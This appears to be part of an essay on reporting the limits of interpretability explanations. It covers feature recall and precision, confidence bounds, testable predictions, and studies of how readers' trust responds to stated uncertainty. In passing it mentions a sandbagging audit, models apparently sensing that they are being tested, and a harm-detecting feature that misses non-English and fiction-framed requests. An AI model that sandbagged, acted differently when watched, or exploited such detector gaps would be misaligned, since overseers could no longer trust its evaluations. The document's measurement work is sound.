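In an invented example, a team tests a feature on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The feature activates on 620 of the harmful requests and 30 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 620 out of 650, or 95.4%, and its recall is 62%. Of the 380 misses, 240 are not in English, 80 are in English but framed as fiction, and 60 have no apparent pattern. If the test contained no other requests that were non-English or framed as fiction, the feature missed every request of those kinds and activated on 620 of the remaining 680 harmful requests, or 91%.

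The team could describe the feature in any of these ways:

- **Generic:** "This feature responds to harmful requests."
- **With rates:** "This feature activated on 62% of harmful requests, and 95.4% of the requests that activated it were harmful."
- **With named exceptions:** "This feature activates on harmful requests, except those that are not in English or are framed as fiction. It also missed 60 of the other 680, and we don't know why."

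Suppose a reader of each description has to predict whether the feature will activate on each of another 1,000 harmful requests with the same mix. The reader of the generic might be 95% confident each time that it will, which is about what people inferred from generics about imaginary animals. The table also gives each reader's Brier score, the average squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome (1 if the feature activates, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

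| | Generic | With rates | With named exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence for a plain request in English | 95% | 62% | 91% |
| Confidence for a request in another language | 95% | 62% | About 0% |
| Correct yes-or-no predictions | 620 | 620 | 940 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The rates correct the reader's overconfidence but don't help her predict any particular case, because her best guess is "yes" for every request whether she thinks the chance is 95% or 62%. The rates may be enough for her to decide whether to use the feature as a filter, but she needs the named exceptions to know which requests will get past it.

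Named exceptions also help when the mix of requests changes. If half of all harmful requests were in other languages, and the share of fiction among the English ones stayed the same, recall would fall to about 41%. A reader of the third description could predict this drop, while a reader given only the rates would still expect 62%.

However, the team can't identify an exception just by counting misses. Suppose instead that 600 of the 1,000 harmful requests had been in other languages, and the feature had activated on 360 of them. The 240 it missed would still be most of the 380 misses. But it would have missed 40% of the requests in other languages and 35% of those in English, so language would hardly matter. The team needs to report how many requests of each kind activated the feature as well as how many did not.

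Precision needs similar care because it depends on how common harmful requests are. The 95.4% figure comes from a test in which half the requests were harmful. In a real service, perhaps one request in 1,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, the feature would activate on about 620 harmful ones and 3% of the harmless ones, or about 29,970, so its precision would be 2%. A reader can make this correction only if the team says how many harmless requests it tested, and none of the three descriptions includes that number.

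The 60 unexplained misses are like the error nodes in a graph. Reporting them shows how many misses the named exceptions don't cover and keeps the reader from treating the rule as complete. The count doesn't show whether the 60 are noise or share an undiscovered cause.

### When a test finds no exceptions

A team that finds no exceptions still can't claim that there are none. If the true exception rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no exceptions in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

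*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, an explanation with no exceptions in 100 random cases could still have an exception rate of about 3%. That figure is a 95% confidence bound, so the true rate is probably lower, but the test can't rule out any rate below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that exceptions are rarer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random cases without one.

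By this rule, the feature that activated on 100 conversations out of 100 might stay inactive in up to 3% of similar conversations. Lindsey and colleagues tested conversations that opened with a short question or statement, so the limit doesn't apply to conversations that open with a long one. In the sandbagging audit, finding no serious case in 850 transcripts would put the limit at about 0.35%, if the sample was random and the language model used for flagging would have caught every serious case.

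The cases must also be independent. A hundred paraphrases of five requests may provide little more evidence than five cases, and with five cases the exact formula allows an exception rate as high as 45%. The cases must come from the whole scope of the description, so texts chosen because they activate the feature don't count.

A feature can also have a low overall miss rate but miss every case in a small subgroup, like the fraud requests in the earlier example. A team that cares about a particular subgroup therefore has to test that subgroup separately.

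### Predictions that could fail

Besides reporting what happened in a test, a researcher can say in advance what would count against her explanation. Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers should do this more often, specifying which outcomes would support each hypothesis and which would refute it. One of their cautionary examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's parameters and found that several methods still produced nearly identical maps, so those maps would have looked convincing whatever the model had learned.

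A generic description has a similar weakness. "This feature responds to harmful requests" is hard to refute because some people would accept it at 50% recall and others wouldn't. A test could clearly refute "this feature activates on at least 90% of plainly worded harmful requests in English". Ayonrinde and Jaburi require any valid explanation of a model's mechanisms to make testable predictions, and they value success on data that the researcher didn't have when she wrote the explanation.

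Researchers usually test a circuit explanation by intervening on the model. If Claude really gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, replacing its Texas features with California features should make it answer "Sacramento". When Lindsey and colleagues made this replacement, Claude did answer "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

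Such tests can be easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually change several features together, try the change at different layers and report the layer with the largest effect. They also check only the general direction of the effect, although their graphs imply much finer predictions. When they tested these predictions more thoroughly, the results were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

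Predictions are especially useful when nobody can check an explanation directly. For example, a prose reading might be that a model suspects it is being tested, which nobody can observe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues correctly predicted that such readings would be more common in evaluations than in real use, and less common when they rewrote an evaluation to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the readings reflect something about how test-like a situation seems to the model, but it doesn't show that any particular reading is correct or how often the readings are wrong.

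### Long lists of exceptions

One objection to listing exceptions is that readers will lose track of the finding. Ameisen and colleagues report that their graphs take considerable time to understand even after they remove most of the nodes, and they conclude that their accounts of the model are necessarily simplified. A feature description that listed 380 misses would be just as hard to read, and few people would consult it.

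Most of the benefit of listing exceptions comes from a few large ones. In the invented example, the generic description leads to 620 correct predictions out of 1,000. Adding "except those not in English" raises this to 860, and adding "or framed as fiction" raises it to 940. Listing the remaining 60 misses individually would add at most one correct prediction each, and none for requests that never come up again. The team can report how many there are and put the texts in an appendix.

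Trying to explain all 60 could make the description worse. With enough effort, the team would find something many of them share, such as a mention of money, but the pattern might be an accident of the sample. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such modifications to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to rescue their account of the planets. The team can test an exception on new requests to find out whether it is worth the added complexity. The same applies to the exceptions for language and fiction, since the team found them by looking through the misses.

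The team could also avoid exceptions by narrowing the description to "plainly worded harmful requests in English", which is short and has a recall of 91%. Like an anchor with extra conditions, though, this description has fewer exceptions because it applies to fewer cases, and it leaves out what the feature does in the rest. A reader might assume that nobody had tested requests in other languages, when the feature missed all 240 of them. Those misses matter more than the 91% to a reader who wants to know whether the feature can detect harmful requests.

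When a feature misses many cases and the misses follow no pattern, the writer can't name specific kinds of exception but can still give the rate. "Activated on 62 of 100 harmful requests" is hardly longer than "responds to harmful requests", and it fits anywhere the generic statement would, including diagram labels and summaries.

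## How readers respond when limits are stated

Stating an explanation's limits could bring readers' trust closer to its accuracy. It could also make them trust every explanation less, or trust this one more because the writer seems candid. A drop in trust is easy to mistake for better calibration. Suppose one feature activates on 95% of harmful requests and another on 55%. A reader sees the same generic description of both and expects 95% for each. If a caveat lowered both estimates to 75%, she would be right on average, but 20 points too low for the first feature and 20 points too high for the second. She would also be no better at telling them apart.

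### Inventing an answer that isn't there

Xuan, Small and colleagues found that people seldom notice when an explanation leaves a question open. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), three of the same researchers, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, looked into why this happens and how to correct it. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each person studied three explanations of one applicant's score. A chart showed how much each of six factors, such as the share of payments made on time, had raised or lowered the score. A counterfactual gave the smallest changes that would lead to a different result. A set of curves showed how the score would change if one factor varied and the others stayed the same.

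The interviewers asked which factors had mattered most, whether a given factor had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions. Participants mostly understood what each one showed, but they rarely concluded that an answer was missing. All nine used the curves to rank the factors by importance. One said that on-time payment had "the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". A steep curve means that the score would change quickly if the payment rate changed, not that the current rate contributed a lot to the current score. Seven made a similar mistake with the counterfactual, assuming that the factors that had to change were the most important.

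Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". Whether an inference from an explanation is valid depends on the method behind it, and readers who can't see the method guess. Feature descriptions seem leaky in the same way. A reader who doesn't know that the description "responds to harmful requests" came from a few strongly activating texts may guess that somebody tested the feature on harmful requests in general.

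The interviewers then showed all three explanations together, so that every question had an answer on the screen. Participants often kept using the explanation they preferred. One had ranked the factors from the curves, saw that the chart seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that curves can show importance. Another found the chart confusing and ignored it. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct the mistakes either. Nine interviews without a comparison group can't show how often extra explanations fail. But nobody had told these participants that their first inference was unsupported, and telling them seemed a promising approach.

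### Stating the limit and filling the gap

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that tells users when the explanation on the screen can't answer their question. It gives the reason, then shows them an explanation that can.

Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, who saw either the importance chart or the curves. A third of them saw only the explanation and a brief note about what it showed. Another third used a restricted chatbot that stated the limit but offered no second explanation, and the rest used the full version. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation".

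| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limit stated | Limit stated and second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Each improvement in the first two rows is statistically significant. The last row suggests that people had not simply become more doubtful. If the chatbot had only taught them to say "cannot tell", they would have done worse on the questions that the chart did answer, and they did better. The full chatbot also improved answers to the answerable questions about the curves, by 13.4 points. (The exact sizes need some caution. The paper gives overall accuracies for the chart of 49.3% without a chatbot and 76.0% with the full one, but the separate figures imply about 44% and 72%.)

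The study only partly separates the effect of stating the limit from the effect of adding a second explanation. Stating the limit helped, and adding the second explanation helped more, but no group received the second explanation alone. Xuan and colleagues left this condition out because it had not worked reliably in the interviews, though it might still have helped some people. The further gains of 16 and 26 points could therefore come from the second explanation alone or from its combination with the stated limit.

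Other parts of the design favoured both chatbots over the explanation alone. People who used a chatbot spent six or seven minutes with it and were told the goal was to identify what the explanation could and couldn't tell them. The chatbots also drew on notes listing misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of misreading. So the experiment shows that people can learn to avoid mistakes the designers already know about. A team describing a feature would first have to find out which mistakes its readers make.

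Participants didn't rate their trust or confidence, so the study can't show whether either became better calibrated. They did rate whether the explanation was detailed enough. People who had learned the limits of the importance chart rated it as less detailed than people who had not, and adding the second explanation reversed the drop. Ratings of the curves did not differ significantly. Stating limits may therefore make an explanation seem worse while helping people to read it correctly. Even when tested straight after using the full chatbot, people gave wrong answers to more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

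The idea of a second explanation comes from an earlier proposal. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, argue that an explanation leaves out too much for anyone to list, and that a long list of limits could overwhelm readers or erode their trust. They would instead pair it with a complementary explanation that supplies whatever readers are most likely to get wrong. If *X* is the first explanation and *Y* the second, the information gained from adding *Y* is

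IG(*Y*, *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

*H*(*Y*) is the amount of intelligible information in *Y*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount that the two explanations share. The pair with the largest gain is not necessarily the best, because readers struggle to connect two explanations that have nothing in common. In one example, a patient sees a chart showing that cholesterol contributes most to his predicted risk of a heart attack, and may conclude that lowering it would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that he needs smaller changes to both blood pressure and exercise.

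The proposal offers only rough proxies for *H*, such as an explanation's length, and includes no user study. Neither it nor the 2026 experiment settles whether complementary explanations work better than stating the limits. For a feature description, a natural complement would be a random sample of harmful requests with the misses marked.

### A range, a vague caveat and a single word

More of the evidence on trust comes from research on science communication. In the first of five experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw either a range or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat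 higher or lower". Average trust in the figure was 4.52 out of 7 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

Across four experiments, giving a range around a number lowered readers' trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague sentence about its uncertainty lowered trust by 0.55. The sentence also lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range made almost no difference. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate with or without a range. The range made the rate seem slightly less certain but had no significant effect on trust.

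Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" to a number had no measurable effect on how certain readers thought it was or how much they trusted it. If feature labels work the same way, a label such as "roughly, harmful requests" would warn hardly any readers that it is imprecise.

A larger study found the same pattern, with smaller effects. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second experiment with 2,309 people in the UK, the sentence lowered trust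 in the number by 0.36 points and the range had no significant effect. Neither caveat significantly raised trust in the number or its source in either experiment.

Stating a range reduces trust only slightly, which may reassure communicators but is less clearly good for calibration. The true hospital figure could have been twice the one given, so a careful reader should have relied on the 17% much less. To test whether people respond to the size of a range, Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the one around the unemployment figure and changed the vague sentence to match. The size made no significant difference to how uncertain the figure seemed, and its effect on trust was small and uneven. The researchers suggest that readers didn't have enough context to tell a wide range from a narrow one. A recall of 62 out of 100 is easier to judge, so readers might respond to it more sensibly.

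A feature description needs an exception rate, which is also a different kind of number from a range. A range indicates how far an estimate may be from the truth. These experiments show that a vague caveat reduces trust more than a range does, but they don't test exception rates.

Writers can also name the exceptions, but there is less evidence on how readers respond. The Explanation Navigator study compared a named limit with no stated limit, but not with a vague caveat or a number. Kon and Lombrozo collected ratings of a vague caveat and a named exception, but their published analysis covers neither. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a trial of vaccine announcements, combined a range with a reason for the uncertainty and other wording, so it can't separate their effects.

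A named exception might well reduce warranted trust less than a vague caveat does. "Except requests that are not in English" gives readers no reason to doubt the feature on English requests, while "with some exceptions" gives them a reason to doubt it on every request. An experimenter could test this by giving readers one of the two versions and asking about each kind of request separately.

### When candour raises trust

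Some studies of science news have found that stating limits raises trust. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe an experiment by Jensen in which students read news articles about cancer research with few or many caveats. When the caveats came from the scientists who had done the research, students rated both the scientists and the journalists as more trustworthy. A replication in shopping malls found higher ratings only for the journalists. But in a more recent study, people had less trust in a scientist who called an estimate of how common long COVID is "of limited significance". People may have taken such a strong caveat as a reason to ignore the estimate.

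Who states the uncertainty also affects trust, though not in a consistent direction. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, Jensen and colleagues found in another study that trust in the medical profession rose when outside researchers, rather than the scientists responsible, raised the doubts. Experts who contradict one another tend to lose credibility compared with experts who agree that the matter is uncertain. Interpretability teams that publish contradictory explanations of the same model might therefore lose credibility even if each team is careful to state its own limits.

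Part of the inconsistency may come from measuring trust with a single rating, which would combine judgments of honesty and competence. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* points out that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent.

Research on two-sided messages gives more support for stating limits. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, cite a robust body of work in which people trust such messages more than one-sided ones. In their own experiments, they rewrote persuasive texts to cover risks as well as benefits, state uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings. Readers trusted the information in the balanced text on COVID-19 vaccines about as much as in the persuasive one (5.39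 versus 5.28 out of 7), and they trusted the balanced text on nuclear power more than its persuasive version.

Yet readers of the persuasive text on nuclear power ended up more supportive of nuclear power, although they trusted the text less. So a writer who wants readers to accept a conclusion may gain by leaving out the limits, and a researcher who measured only trust in the text would miss this. The rewriting changed several things at once, so the results can't isolate the effect of the stated uncertainties.

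Trust also depended on what people already believed about the vaccines. Those who doubted that the vaccines were safe and effective trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, while the 14% with the most favourable views trusted the persuasive text slightly more. But when Van der Bles and colleagues added a range or a caveat to migration figures, people's attitudes to immigration made no difference to how they responded.

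Stating limits may also help preserve trust later. In the trial of vaccine announcements, as Gretton and Mastroianni describe it, people learned that a vaccine was less effective than a government representative had said. Their trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less if the first announcement had admitted uncertainty. Researchers who expect to revise their feature labels have a similar reason to admit at the start that the labels are rough.

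### Whether readers see the limits

Stated limits can affect only the readers who reach them. *PRISMA for Abstracts*, a guideline for summarising reviews of medical research, reports that most users of the PubMed database look only at titles and that only half of searches lead to any click. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment also never opened a link to a source. A limitations section near the end of a long paper will reach even fewer people, so the guideline recommends stating the limits of the evidence in the abstract.

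Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, tested this advice on 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials. Each read one of 30 abstracts that favoured a treatment. Half saw a version that added one or two sentences about weaknesses, such as small samples or a lack of blinding, just before the conclusion. This group's average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.4, so the added sentences could have had a small effect but probably not a large one.

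The clinicians may already have allowed for such weaknesses, since their confidence was below the midpoint in both groups. In the paper's example, both versions of the abstract gave the number of trials and patients and mentioned missing data. The added text was also short, typically 27 words, and the favourable conclusion after it stayed the same. Perhaps a limit has more effect when it changes the claim, as in "activated on 62 of 100 harmful requests", because readers can't skip it as they could a separate sentence about weaknesses.

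This trial compared an abstract that stated limits with one that didn't, so it didn't test whether the placement of limits matters. The case for putting limits beside the claim is based on what people read. It is a good case, but people who see the limits may still not respond to them.

### From borrowers and news readers to auditors

These results probably apply best to policymakers. Most of them, like the participants in the credit study, have little technical knowledge of AI, and they often use evidence such as unemployment and migration figures. But they also have advisers and more time, which might help them notice limits that a participant in a 15-minute study would miss.

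The clinicians in the 2014 trial are the nearest equivalent to interpretability researchers, because they were judging the kind of work they did themselves. Researchers still need exceptions to be stated, though. An expert can often guess that a review has small samples, but not that a particular feature misses every request framed as fiction. Xuan and colleagues tested mainly non-technical people and say that future studies should include experts, who can also make wrong assumptions about how an explanation works.

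Auditors' responses are harder to predict. Their job is to doubt what a company tells them, so they may respond like the vaccine sceptics, who trusted the balanced text more. But having doubts about vaccines is different from being sceptical as part of a job. Auditors can also act on a named exception by testing more cases of that kind. Their choice of tests would be a better measure of their response than a trust rating, but none of these studies measured anything like it.

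The source of the report might matter as much as the reader. The unemployment and migration figures came from official statistics, and officials have no product to sell. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study of an acne medication in which people found the messenger less credible when the risk of side effects was given as a range instead of a single figure. A narrow range did not harm a local clinician's credibility, but the same was not true for a pharmaceutical company. An AI company describing its own model is more like the pharmaceutical company, so it may lose some trust by stating limits that an outside evaluator could state with little loss of trust.
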